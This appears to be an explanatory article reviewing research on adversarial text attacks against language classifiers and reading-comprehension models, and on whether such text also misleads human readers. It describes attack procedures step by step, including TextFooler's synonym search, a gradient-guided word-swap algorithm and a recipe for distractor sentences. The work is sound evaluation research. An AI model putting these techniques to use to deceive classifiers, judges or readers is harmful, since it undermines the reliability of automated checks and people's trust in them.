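# Whether adversarial text that fools models also misleads human readers

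## What does it mean for a text to fool a model, and to mislead a reader?

Adversarial text is text altered or written to make a language model give a wrong output, for example when it classifies film reviews as positive or negative, answers questions about a passage, or assigns grades. Researchers adopted the idea from image recognition in the later 2010s, and most of the work since then has concerned the models. How the same text affects human readers is a separate question that few studies have addressed. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), a paper on text attacks that exploit human perception, still describes research on the human side as limited.

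Noticing that a text has been tampered with, understanding it, and judging whether it is true are different abilities, so a result about one is weak evidence about the others. A reader may notice tampering in a sentence and still understand it perfectly, miss the tampering and misread the sentence, or read a false claim correctly and believe it.

### A panda and a film review

The standard image case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and nudged its pixel values up or down by a tiny amount, after which the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled the picture a gibbon. To a person the two pictures look the same. The change made to the original is the perturbation, written η, and the recipe for it fits on one line:

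η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's internal parameters and J the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, and ε sets the size of the step. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

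Such a small step works because there are so many pixels. In a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the perturbation shifts the output by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the step, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.01 (invented figures), changing each input by 0.007 shifts the output by 10.5. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

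In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) attacked a version of BERT, a language model, that they had trained to classify film reviews. The model correctly labeled one review negative: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." When they changed "film" to "films", the model labeled it positive. An English speaker would almost certainly not read the changed sentence as praise.

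### The main kinds of attack

That review is the product of a word-substitution attack, which replaces words in a text until the model's output changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes one such attack, TextFooler. The attacker sees only the model's answers and confidence scores. The program ranks the words by influence by deleting each in turn and recording how the scores change. Starting with the most influential word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or change the sentence too much, as measured by an automatic similarity score. Then it tries the rest. If any of them flips the model's answer, the program keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

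Other attacks alter characters, for example by changing "foolish" to "fo01ish", an example from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Some leave the original wording alone and add to it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) appended either a grammatical but irrelevant sentence or a meaningless string of words. Other attacks paraphrase a whole sentence.

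All of these differ from the panda because text comes in whole units, whereas an image file can hold a change too slight for the eye to see. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) names this discreteness as the central difficulty of attacking text: the attacker has to search over tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is nothing halfway between "film" and "films". Morris and colleagues conclude that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Since the change can't be invisible, it has to meet some other standard, and they list four: it keeps the meaning, keeps the grammar, alters few characters, or raises no suspicion. A change can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps Shakespeare's meaning and is passable grammar, but anyone who knows the sonnet will suspect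 that the line has been altered.

*Modeling the Attack* (2025), which concerns detectors of machine-written text, includes an exception. Some of its attacks swap a letter for a near-identical one from another alphabet or insert characters that don't show on the screen. The model receives a different input, while the reader sees practically the same page. Such attacks are therefore of little use for studying people, who have no reason to answer differently when they can't see the change. Readers may also miss a change that is visible, because someone who never saw the original review has nothing to compare "films" with.

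### How misled readers drop out of the count

Papers on text attacks use human readers mainly to check the altered text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) defines the two usual checks. An altered text is valid if people give it the same label as the original, and natural if they think a human wrote it.

A text must be valid to count as a successful attack. Jin and colleagues list three conditions for an attack, the first being that "prediction by humans should remain unchanged". *Breaking BERT* (2025), which studies sentiment in tweets, rejects replacing "expensive" with "cheap" because the swap would change a human reader's verdict as well as the model's. Even *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), in which people write the attacks, uses its second group of participants to check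 whether the sentiment stayed the same and the text still read naturally.

This rule makes sense for testing models. If "expensive" has become "cheap", a model that changes its answer may be correct, and a benchmark that marked it wrong would make models look more fragile than they are. But the rule is a serious problem for studying people, because researchers reject any text that changes people's answers as a failed attack, without checking whether some of those people made a mistake. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave 28.14% of the adversarial texts a different label from the original's, and the paper counts this against the attacks.

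*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses the same accounting. Human evaluators judged that 7% of one team's adversarial texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsense. The evaluators may have been right about every text in the 63%, but if a perturbation had misled them into seeing a change of meaning where there was none, that text would have been counted there too.

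Wang and colleagues show how much the rule can shape a dataset. They ran a set of automatic attacks on standard language tasks and showed the surviving texts to five annotators each. They kept a text if at least four of the five agreed and the majority label matched the original, a test they describe as "cannot fool human". According to their abstract, around 90% of generated examples either changed the meaning or misled annotators as well. The breakdown in the body of the paper supports a much smaller figure. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the texts before any annotator saw them, because the texts failed to fool other models or altered too many words. Of the remaining texts, 30–40% were removed because annotators disagreed and 20–30% because the majority label had changed. At the midpoints of those ranges, 1,000 generated texts lose 700 to the automatic filters, 105 to disagreement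 and 75 to changed labels. Only the last two groups could include texts that misled readers, and the paper's data can't show how many did.

The finished benchmark cannot fill the gap either. Its "human accuracy" is the rate at which a randomly chosen annotator's label matches the majority label. Because the majority label counts as correct, this measure cannot detect cases where most annotators were wrong.

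### Was the reader fooled, or did the meaning change?

Another of the reviews in Morris and colleagues praised a film as a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. If a reader also called the new sentence negative, it would be odd to say that the attack fooled her, because she correctly read "baffling" and "sappy" as complaints.

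Two image studies interpret a change in people's answers in opposite ways. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. They conclude that the true label is now 5 and that a model that still answers 3 is wrong. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, also used small perturbations to change people's answers, but they conclude that the perturbations fooled people.

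Both conclusions are defensible, because each study measures its participants against a different standard. Tramèr and colleagues define the true label of an input as the one an "oracle" assigns, and in practice their oracle is a group of people, at least 70% of whom agree. A perturbation that changes most of these people's answers therefore changes the true label by definition. Elsayed and colleagues showed people images for a fraction of a second and judged their answers against what a person sees with no time limit. This standard can show that a hurried viewer made a mistake, but not that an unhurried one did, and they acknowledge that studying the mistakes of unhurried people would require a better ground truth than human labels.

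TextFooler's similarity score tries to check automatically whether a change preserved the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect measure of this kind is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a distance measure always placed inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels, it could be used to classify any new input correctly by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour. Ordinary similarity scores fall short of this, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a study in which 56.5% of attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

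The table lists the possible outcomes for a question with two answers, when both the model and the reader answered the original correctly. "Meaning changed" means that the change made the other answer correct.

| Meaning changed? | Model's answer changed? | Reader's answer changed? | What happened | How a text-attack paper would file it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The attack had no effect | Failed attack |
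| No | Yes | No | Model fooled, reader right | Success |
| No | Yes | Yes | Model fooled, reader misled | Invalid, discarded |
| No | No | Yes | Only the reader misled | Failed attack |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both read the new text correctly | Invalid, discarded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Model right, reader missed the change | Success |
| Yes | No | Yes | Model missed the change, reader right | Failed attack |
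| Yes | No | No | Both missed the change | Failed attack |

An experimenter who records only answers sees only the second and third columns. When the model and the reader both change their answers, she cannot tell whether both new answers are wrong or both are right. The filter also passes some texts it should reject. If a perturbation reverses the meaning and readers don't notice, they keep the original label, so the text counts as valid and a model that correctly changed its answer is recorded as fooled.

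### Tasks that can show a misled reader

To fill in the first column, the experimenter needs a right answer that does not come from readers' opinions. Sentiment labels cannot provide one, because a review's sentiment is more or less how competent readers take it. If a review's "sweet" becomes "sugary" and half the readers move from positive to negative, there is no further fact about the review to consult.

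In arithmetic, by contrast, the correct answer doesn't depend on what readers think. If a crate holds 12 bottles, and Dana buys four crates and gives away six bottles, she has 42 left. Adding the sentence "Her brother's crate holds eight bottles" doesn't change the answer, even if every participant now says 50. The same is true of code. A researcher can give a variable a misleading name, ask people what the program prints, and then run the program to check their answers.

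Questions about a passage work almost as well, because the passage determines the answer, but someone has to read it to find out what that answer is. Jia and Liang define a valid example by what a human would judge correct. Readers' answers can still be checked this way if other people determine the correct answer, with more time or with knowledge of how the attacker built the text. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) uses a task whose correct answer doesn't depend on the text. People and classifiers judge whether a statement is deceptive after a language model has reworded it to seem truthful, which doesn't change whether the author lied.

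A reader is misled if the perturbation causes them to give an answer that is wrong by a standard independent of readers' opinions. Showing that the perturbation caused the error requires a separate measurement, because people also make mistakes on unaltered text.

### Measuring the effect

Excess error is the error rate on adversarial items minus the error rate on matched control items. A good control has an edit about as large and clumsy as the adversarial one, but not designed to fool the model. If the control is the unedited original, any extra errors might come from the awkwardness of edited prose in general.

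In an invented experiment, readers and a model answer four-option questions about short passages. Readers get 9% of the questions wrong on the control passages and 15% on the adversarial passages, an excess error of 6 percentage points. The model gets 10% wrong on the control passages and 70% on the adversarial passages, an excess error of 60 points.

Transfer is the success of an attack built against one system on another system. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that different image classifiers often misclassify the same adversarial example, even when their designs or training data differ. Here the second system is a person, and the transfer ratio puts a number on the carry-over:

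transfer ratio = human excess error ÷ model excess error

In the example, the ratio is 6 ÷ 60, or 0.1. A ratio of 0 would mean that the perturbation did not increase readers' mistakes, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it increased them as much as it increased the model's.

The ratio depends on how the experimenter picks the texts. An attack program searches for texts that make the model fail, so if participants see only the successful attacks, the model's error rate is 100% by construction and the ratio comes out too low. Including the failed attempts, or using the error rate of a second model that played no part in the search, gives a fairer comparison. The ratio is also meaningless when the model's excess error is close to zero.

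Readers may also make extra mistakes merely because a text is harder to read, so it helps to measure the share of answers that move towards the attacker's target. Suppose the attacker in the invented experiment was pushing one of the three wrong options. On the controls, readers chose a wrong option 9% of the time, split evenly at 3% each. If the adversarial text only confuses people, the 15% error rate will also split evenly, and the target will rise from 3% to 5%. If the target instead rises to 9% while the other two options stay at 3%, all six extra points have gone to the target. The excess error is the same in both cases, but only the second shows that the text moved readers towards the attacker's choice.

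These averages don't show whether people and models get the same items wrong. A model and a group of readers could each have an excess error of 20 points but fail on entirely different passages, which would mean the attack had exploited two separate weaknesses. For images, vision researchers have a measure called error consistency, which Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* as an image-by-image comparison of error patterns.

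### Judges and debate

Developers also use models to assess other models' work, where a wrong verdict can do more damage than an error in sorting reviews. A model judge is a language model, or a learned scoring model, that grades answers or decides between competing arguments. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) examines a similar use, in which language models write peer reviews of scientific papers and predict their scores while an attacker perturbs the text they read.

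A human judge is a person who does the same task. She may see a model judge's verdict as she works, or her past verdicts may have trained the model. She can understand every sentence and still reach the wrong verdict, because she has to decide whether the claims are true.

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater writes its whole argument rather than altering an existing text, so there is no original to compare it with. A fair control would be another argument on the same question, of similar length and polish, that nobody had optimised to persuade the judge.

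## Do people notice swapped words, and do they still read the text correctly?

When researchers warn readers that a program may have swapped some words, readers flag most of the altered texts. They also usually give an altered text the same label as the original, though how often varies a lot between attacks. When they give a different label, it is hard to tell whether they misread the text or the swaps changed its meaning.

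### How the search picks its words

TextFooler, described earlier, tries near-synonyms and watches the model's confidence. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) give their attacker full access to the model, which makes the mechanics easier to follow. The model's encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, the vector v, which can be pictured as a point in space. A final layer divides that space into regions, one for each label. The attack pushes the point towards another region, one word at a time:

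1. The program replaces each word in turn with a token the model doesn't know and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. It selects the word that causes the largest fall.
2. It looks up that word's synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English.
3. It estimates the nearest point on the boundary of the current region and works out the direction u from v to that point.
4. It tries each synonym, computes the new vector v′, and measures how far the text has moved towards the boundary: z = (v′ − v) · u.
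5. It keeps the synonym with the largest z, or leaves the word alone if every synonym moves the text the wrong way.
6. If the model's label has changed, the program stops. Otherwise it crosses the word off its list and starts again.

One of their examples is a review panning a dinosaur film, which the model classified as negative with a probability of 84.19%. Changing "boredom" to "ennui" lowered that to 76.55%, then changing "save" to "preserve" lowered it to 62.62%, and changing "unfortunately" to "regrettably" lowered it to 42.93%, so the model classified the review as positive. The reviewer's complaint is now that there aren't enough dinosaurs to "preserve us from our ennui", which is a little pompous but still clearly negative.

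Changing a single word is sometimes enough to make a model misclassify a text. In a news item about the execution of a man who had murdered eight schoolchildren, the program changed "killer" to "slayer". The model's probability for the correct topic, World, fell from 98.20% to 1.60%, and it classified the story as Sports.

The program stops as soon as the model's label changes, and no part of this procedure is designed to affect readers. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) found in *Elephant in the Room* that TextFooler's texts often end up just across the boundary, where the model gives the two labels nearly equal scores.

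Meng and Wattenhofer's program searches greedily, taking the best available swap at each step and never going back. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) instead keeps a population of altered texts and improves them over many generations. Morris and colleagues compared this kind of search with TextFooler's greedy search under the same strict rules about which swaps were allowed. The population search succeeded on 12.0% of film-review sentences and the greedy search on 10.6%, but the population search queried the model about 4,432 times per sentence, compared with 27 for the greedy search.

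For a human reader, the source of the replacement words probably matters more than the search method. A thesaurus offers words with related meanings. Some attacks instead use a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, and accept any word that fits. In "the acting was ___", both "superb" and "wooden" fit, so a swap can read smoothly and still reverse the meaning.

### A survey of 378 readers

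Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-substitution attacks on versions of DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that classified film and business reviews as positive or negative. The attacks produced 25,283 texts that fooled the models. The team drew 3,168 of these, none longer than 50 words, for a questionnaire.

Of the 378 participants, 178 were recruited through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. The questionnaire first defined a computer-altered text as one in which a program has replaced some words. Each participant then saw five adversarial texts mixed with five originals, and never two versions of the same text. Participants labelled each text positive or negative, answered questions about its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

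Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the adversarial texts, compared with 88.78% of the untouched ones. They called 60.33% of the adversarial texts computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the untouched ones. They also compared adversarial texts with their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The last column of the table shows these ratings.

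| Attack | How it finds replacements | Readers gave the original label | Readers called it altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
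| BERTAttack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| Untouched originals | – | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Four of the attacks (IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA) barely changed readers' labels, and their results do not differ significantly from those for the original texts. With BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than chance at recovering the original label. The overall figure of 71.86% therefore depends heavily on which attacks the team chose. Without BAE and CLARE, it rises to about 78%, weighted by the number of judgements on each attack.

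The table also shows little connection between how often readers flagged an attack's texts and how often they gave those texts the original label. Readers flagged the Kuleshov texts more often than the BAE texts, yet they were far more likely to give the Kuleshov texts their original label. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.09, though nine points give only a rough estimate.

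### How good are readers at spotting an altered text?

The 60.33% flagging rate overstates readers' skill, because they also flagged about a fifth of the texts that nobody had touched. Psychologists separate skill from a general readiness to say "altered" with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered texts that readers flag, the false-alarm rate is the share of untouched texts they flag, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Here d′ is 0.26 − (−0.79), or about 1.05. A d′ of 0 would mean readers were guessing. At 1.05, a reader who saw equal numbers of altered and untouched texts and favoured neither answer would be right about 70% of the time.

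This d′ is approximate because the rates pool people who probably differed in how readily they became suspicious, which tends to make d′ too low. The rates also pool the attacks, and d′ for individual attacks ranges from about 0.70 for FGA to 1.27 for PSO.

Morris and colleagues ran a similar test with only ten participants, who told real sentences from film reviews apart from TextFooler-altered ones 69.2% of the time. That is close to the 70% that the TextFooler figures from Dyrmishi and colleagues imply for an even mix.

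Altered texts are presumably much rarer outside a study. If 5% of texts were altered and readers flagged at the same rates as in the survey, then out of 1,000 texts they would flag 30 of the 50 altered ones and 204 of the 950 unaltered ones. Only 30 of the 234 flagged texts, about 13%, would be altered. A flag would raise the chance that a text is altered from 5% to 13%, but anyone who discarded every flagged text would mostly be discarding unaltered ones. About 26% of all texts would have to be altered for half of the flags to be correct.

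Real readers also get no warning. The participants knew about word-replacing programs before they read anything, and half of the texts in the first part of the questionnaire were altered. People reading reviews on their phones would probably flag fewer texts, whether altered or not. The survey can't show how many would suspect anything unprompted.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked readers to point to the changed words. In texts they had already called altered, readers found 45.28% of these words. When told how many words the program had changed and asked to mark exactly that many, readers found 52.38%. Random marking would have found about 23%, judging by the distribution of perturbation sizes in the appendix.

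Readers seem to recognize altered texts by their lack of clarity. They called 86.8% of the adversarial texts altered when they found the meaning "not clear", but only 25.5% when they found it "very clear", which is close to the 21.43% of original texts they called altered.

The grammar results may be reversed. The authors report that readers flagged 73.0% of the texts in which they saw no grammar errors as suspicious, and 44.6% of those in which they saw some. They conclude that grammar errors don't explain suspicion. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting errors, readers were more suspicious of bad grammar, as one would expect. The same mistake would explain why CLARE has the highest rate of errors when readers saw its texts alone (53.8%) and the lowest rate of added errors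 when they saw the originals alongside (16.4%). It would also explain why readers seemed to report fewer errors as more words were changed, while an automatic grammar checker found more.

### Why the fall in agreement does not show that readers were misled

Agreement with the original label fell by 17 percentage points, from 88.78% to 71.86%. Some readers may have changed their answers because the meaning had changed, as with the "sappy motorbike" review, so the increase in reader error may be smaller than 17 points.

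Overall agreement with the original labels could fall to 71.86% without the attacks misleading any reader. Suppose the attacks actually reversed the sentiment of about 22% of the texts, and readers understood every altered text as well as they understood the originals. They would then give the original label to 88.78% of the texts that kept their sentiment and 11.22% of the texts that lost it, which works out to 71.86% overall.

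The 71.86% agreement is equally consistent with attacks that reversed no text's sentiment but left about 44% of the texts so garbled that readers had to guess. The questionnaire offered only "positive" and "negative", so a guess would match the original label half of the time. In that case, the perturbation would have caused errors by making the text unreadable rather than by making readers believe something false.

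The ratings of meaning tend to support the first account. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between how well the meaning survived and how often readers gave the original label is about 0.87. BAE and CLARE, which fill gaps with whatever words fit, score lowest on both measures. The results by language proficiency also tend to support the first account. Native speakers gave the original label 70.7% of the time, and people with limited working proficiency did so 72.4% of the time. If confusing prose were the main reason readers gave a different label, the less proficient readers should have done so more often.

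Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. A reader misled by a swap might also report that the meaning had changed, although seeing the original alongside should make that less likely. Confusion surely plays some part too, because readers rated the clarity of the adversarial texts at 2.60 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the sentiment of altered reviews and let them answer that they couldn't tell, which helps to distinguish readers who took the opposite meaning from those who were confused. They tested the best three of six attacks, with 50 texts for each setting, and concluded that most attacks produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label. TextFooler was an exception on naturalness. At its stronger setting, workers found its texts slightly more fluent than the originals. This seems to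 conflict with the larger survey, in which readers flagged 61.5% of TextFooler texts, but Xu and colleagues asked how natural a text read, not whether a computer had tampered with it.

The survey did not independently check the meaning of each altered text. It didn't need to, because its purpose was to test the attacks.

### Studies that reported little effect

Papers that introduce an attack tend to evaluate it more favorably. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, for instance, reports that human evaluators still classified its altered texts correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues tabulated how earlier papers had tested their attacks with human participants. Three papers had no participants, the TextFooler paper had two, and most of the others had between three and six. The TextBugger paper had 297 participants but checked naturalness only for individual words.

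Meng and Wattenhofer checked this more carefully than most. They took 100 adversarial texts and their originals from each of two datasets, showed each text to five crowdworkers, and used the majority answer as the label. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92% on the originals to 90% on the adversarial versions. On news articles, which the workers sorted into four topics, it fell from 90% to 81%. Meng and Wattenhofer conclude that their adversarial examples are hard for people to recognise.

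That conclusion fits the film reviews better than the news articles. With 100 texts in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±8 points for the reviews and ±10 for the news. The two-point fall is therefore consistent with both no effect and a 10-point fall. Workers also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had replaced words. The average for the news articles rose from 2.18 to 3.16, so the workers clearly noticed something.

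Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, hired 533 crowdworkers, more than any other study here. Their attack adds a sentence to a passage without changing the original wording. For example, it appends "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" to a passage stating that Jonathan Powell suspended a television series in 1989. When asked who ended the series in 1989, the model then answers Trump instead of Powell.

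Of the 533 workers, 28 compared the quality of the texts and 505 did the reading tasks. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 95% to 82%, and the score on questions about a passage fell from about 91 to between 82 and 83, though the authors describe human performance as "barely affected". The experiment is also smaller than the number of workers suggests, because they all judged the same 100 pairs of texts for each task.

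The results on questions about passages deserve more weight than those on sentiment, because the added sentence doesn't change the correct answer. The passage results suggest that readers made extra mistakes. For one version of the attack, readers lost 8 points and BERT lost 55, a transfer ratio of about 0.15.

But most of the wrong answers were not the false answer that the program had planted, so the text seems to have confused readers more than it steered them. Wang, Pei and colleagues also blame their scoring method, which broke ties between workers' answers at random. Picking the tied answer closest to the truth would have raised the score on the adversarial passages from 82.9 to 89.2. However, they don't give a corrected score for the original passages, which might have risen too.

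### When people choose the words

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* describes an experiment in which 43 crowdworkers tried to fool the RoBERTa language model by swapping words in film reviews. They saw the model's response after every attempt. They succeeded on 86% of the reviews when there were no rules about meaning or grammar, and on 49% when they had to preserve both.

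Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered texts. Of the human-made texts that fooled the model, only 58% kept their original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the four algorithms. The workers could see the model's response while trying to change it, which probably led them to choose words that also changed the review's meaning.

In the same experiment, 90% of the human-edited texts that failed to fool the model kept their sentiment, against 58% of those that succeeded. The edits that changed the model's answer were therefore much more likely to change people's answers too. The algorithms show a smaller gap in the same direction. For the genetic attack, 98% of the failed texts and 86% of the successful ones kept their sentiment.

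The amount of editing doesn't explain the gap. Among the texts that kept their sentiment, the genetic attack had replaced 14.0% of the words in its failures and only 6.9% in its successes. In a fair share of the successful attacks, the model's changed label seems to have been correct because the edits had changed the review's sentiment. Alternatively, the reviews that resisted attack may have had stronger sentiment to begin with, which made them easy for both the model and the raters to classify.

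### Why the numbers differ so much

Two teams ran the BAE attack with default settings and got very different results. Readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave its texts the original label 55.4% of the time, whereas raters in the experiment with human-made swaps judged that 82% of its successful texts had kept their sentiment.

| Study | Texts | Words changed | How the researchers combined answers | Agreement on originals | Agreement on altered texts |
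|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of at most 50 words | Up to 40% | Counted each answer | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| Meng and Wattenhofer | Film reviews, averaging 258 words | About 3% | Majority of five | 92% | 90% |
| Meng and Wattenhofer | News articles, averaging 43 words | About 15% | Majority of five | 90% | 81% |
| Wang, Pei and colleagues | Business reviews | None (sentence added) | Majority | 95% | 82% |
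| *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* | Full film reviews | About 4–8% | Average rating | Not given as a percentage | 58% (people's swaps), 82–93% (algorithms) |

Whether people still read an altered review correctly probably depends largely on its length. A long review states its opinion many times, so a few swaps can't hide it. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in one review, making a sentence call the film one of the neatest the reviewer had ever seen. Raters still gave the full review an average of 1.0, the most negative score possible. In a 20-word review, they might have had only that sentence to judge by.

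The share of words changed also differs greatly. By the counts in the survey's appendix, about 63% of the label judgements concerned texts in which the program had changed more than a fifth of the words. That must have made the texts easier to spot, and suspicion did rise with the share of words changed. The share is a weaker explanation for the labels, because it did not correlate with how often readers kept the original label. One badly chosen word can reverse the meaning of a short review that ten harmless swaps might leave intact.

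Results also depend on how researchers combine readers' answers. If each reader independently kept the original label 72% of the time, a majority of five would keep it 86% of the time. Real readers tend to misread the same texts, so the increase is smaller in practice, but a majority vote still hides individual misreadings. The experiment with human-made swaps averaged several ratings per text, then dropped 80 texts whose average fell exactly in the middle of the scale. The sentiment of those texts was the hardest to read, so leaving them out probably makes the attacks look better at preserving sentiment.

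Finally, the researchers asked different questions. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, but Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 out of 5 means "agree". TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Morris and colleagues didn't ask anyone to label the texts, so their results can't show whether the changes would have altered people's labels. But they found these problems with ten participants, so small samples alone can't explain the earlier papers' favorable conclusions.

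Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until judges agreed, on average, that its swaps preserved the meaning. Judges' accuracy at telling altered sentences from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, and the attack's success rate on the same film-review sentences fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Most of its earlier success had depended on swaps that people would not accept as preserving the meaning.

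### Older models and newer rewrites

The models in these experiments are old. BERT dates from 2018, DistilBERT and RoBERTa from 2019, and some of the attacks targeted a type of recurrent network invented in 1997. Their age matters less for the findings about human readers than for those about models, since people haven't changed. But attackers can now have a large language model rewrite a whole passage instead of swapping words one by one.

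Newer attacks don't necessarily preserve the original meaning better. Evaluators in the 2025 BeamAttack study judged that very few of one team's texts had kept their meaning. The 2025 study of reworded deceptive statements is closer to the newer kind of attack, but its participants could misjudge whether a writer was lying even if they read the text correctly.

Any estimate of how often people would notice a fluent rewrite is therefore partly a guess. The texts in these experiments contain phrases that a competent language model would not write, such as "a grates, lanky flick", which TextFooler made from "a grating, emaciated flick". In the survey, readers flagged the clearest adversarial texts only slightly more often than the originals. If readers judge by clarity, they would probably miss most fluent rewrites.

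## Are people thrown off by added sentences, misspellings or nonsense?

Jia and Liang tested whether adding a misleading sentence to a passage made people and models answer questions about it incorrectly. They used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. With the added sentence, people made a few more mistakes and models made many more.

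### How the fake answer gets into the paragraph

One paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When asked who was 38 in that game, a model called BiDAF answered correctly. The researchers then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

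They produced such sentences in four steps:

1. A program alters the question, so that a statement built from it won't answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here 38 became 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. It has one stock answer for each of 26 types, and for a person the answer is "Jeff Dean".
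3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, which gives up to five versions. Three more workers throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

The main attack tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler attack picks one surviving version at random and adds it without running the model.

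Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled BiDAF and found only one that arguably answered the question. Some of the others are absurd, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." The sentences fooled the models because they share many words with the question. BiDAF was more likely to still answer correctly when the original paragraph repeated part of the question word for word. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

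Training on such sentences helped only a little once the attack changed. A retrained BiDAF scored 70.4 on the original attack, up from 34.8, but only 39.2 when the researchers moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the original fake answers, such as "Jeff Dean".

### Why the worst of five versions exaggerates the effect on people

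To test people, Jia and Liang showed each paragraph and question to three crowdworkers, who copied the answer out of the paragraph. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three differed.

They scored people and models by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. F1 combines the fraction of words in the given answer that are correct with the fraction of words in the correct answer that were given. For example, "quarterback John Elway" scores 80 out of 100 when the correct answer is "John Elway". The table shows the average scores.

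| | Original paragraph | One random version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Four main models | 75.6 | 43.4 | 31.3 |
| All sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

The 13.1-point drop in people's score in the last column overstates how easily they are distracted. People make occasional mistakes on any paragraph, and counting only the worst of several attempts makes those mistakes more likely to lower the score.

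Suppose that a question has three altered versions, that a separate group of workers answers each one, and that the added sentences distract nobody. Treating F1 as the chance of being right, each group is right 92.6% of the time, just as on the original paragraphs. The question counts as right only if all three groups are right:

0.926 × 0.926 × 0.926 ≈ 0.794

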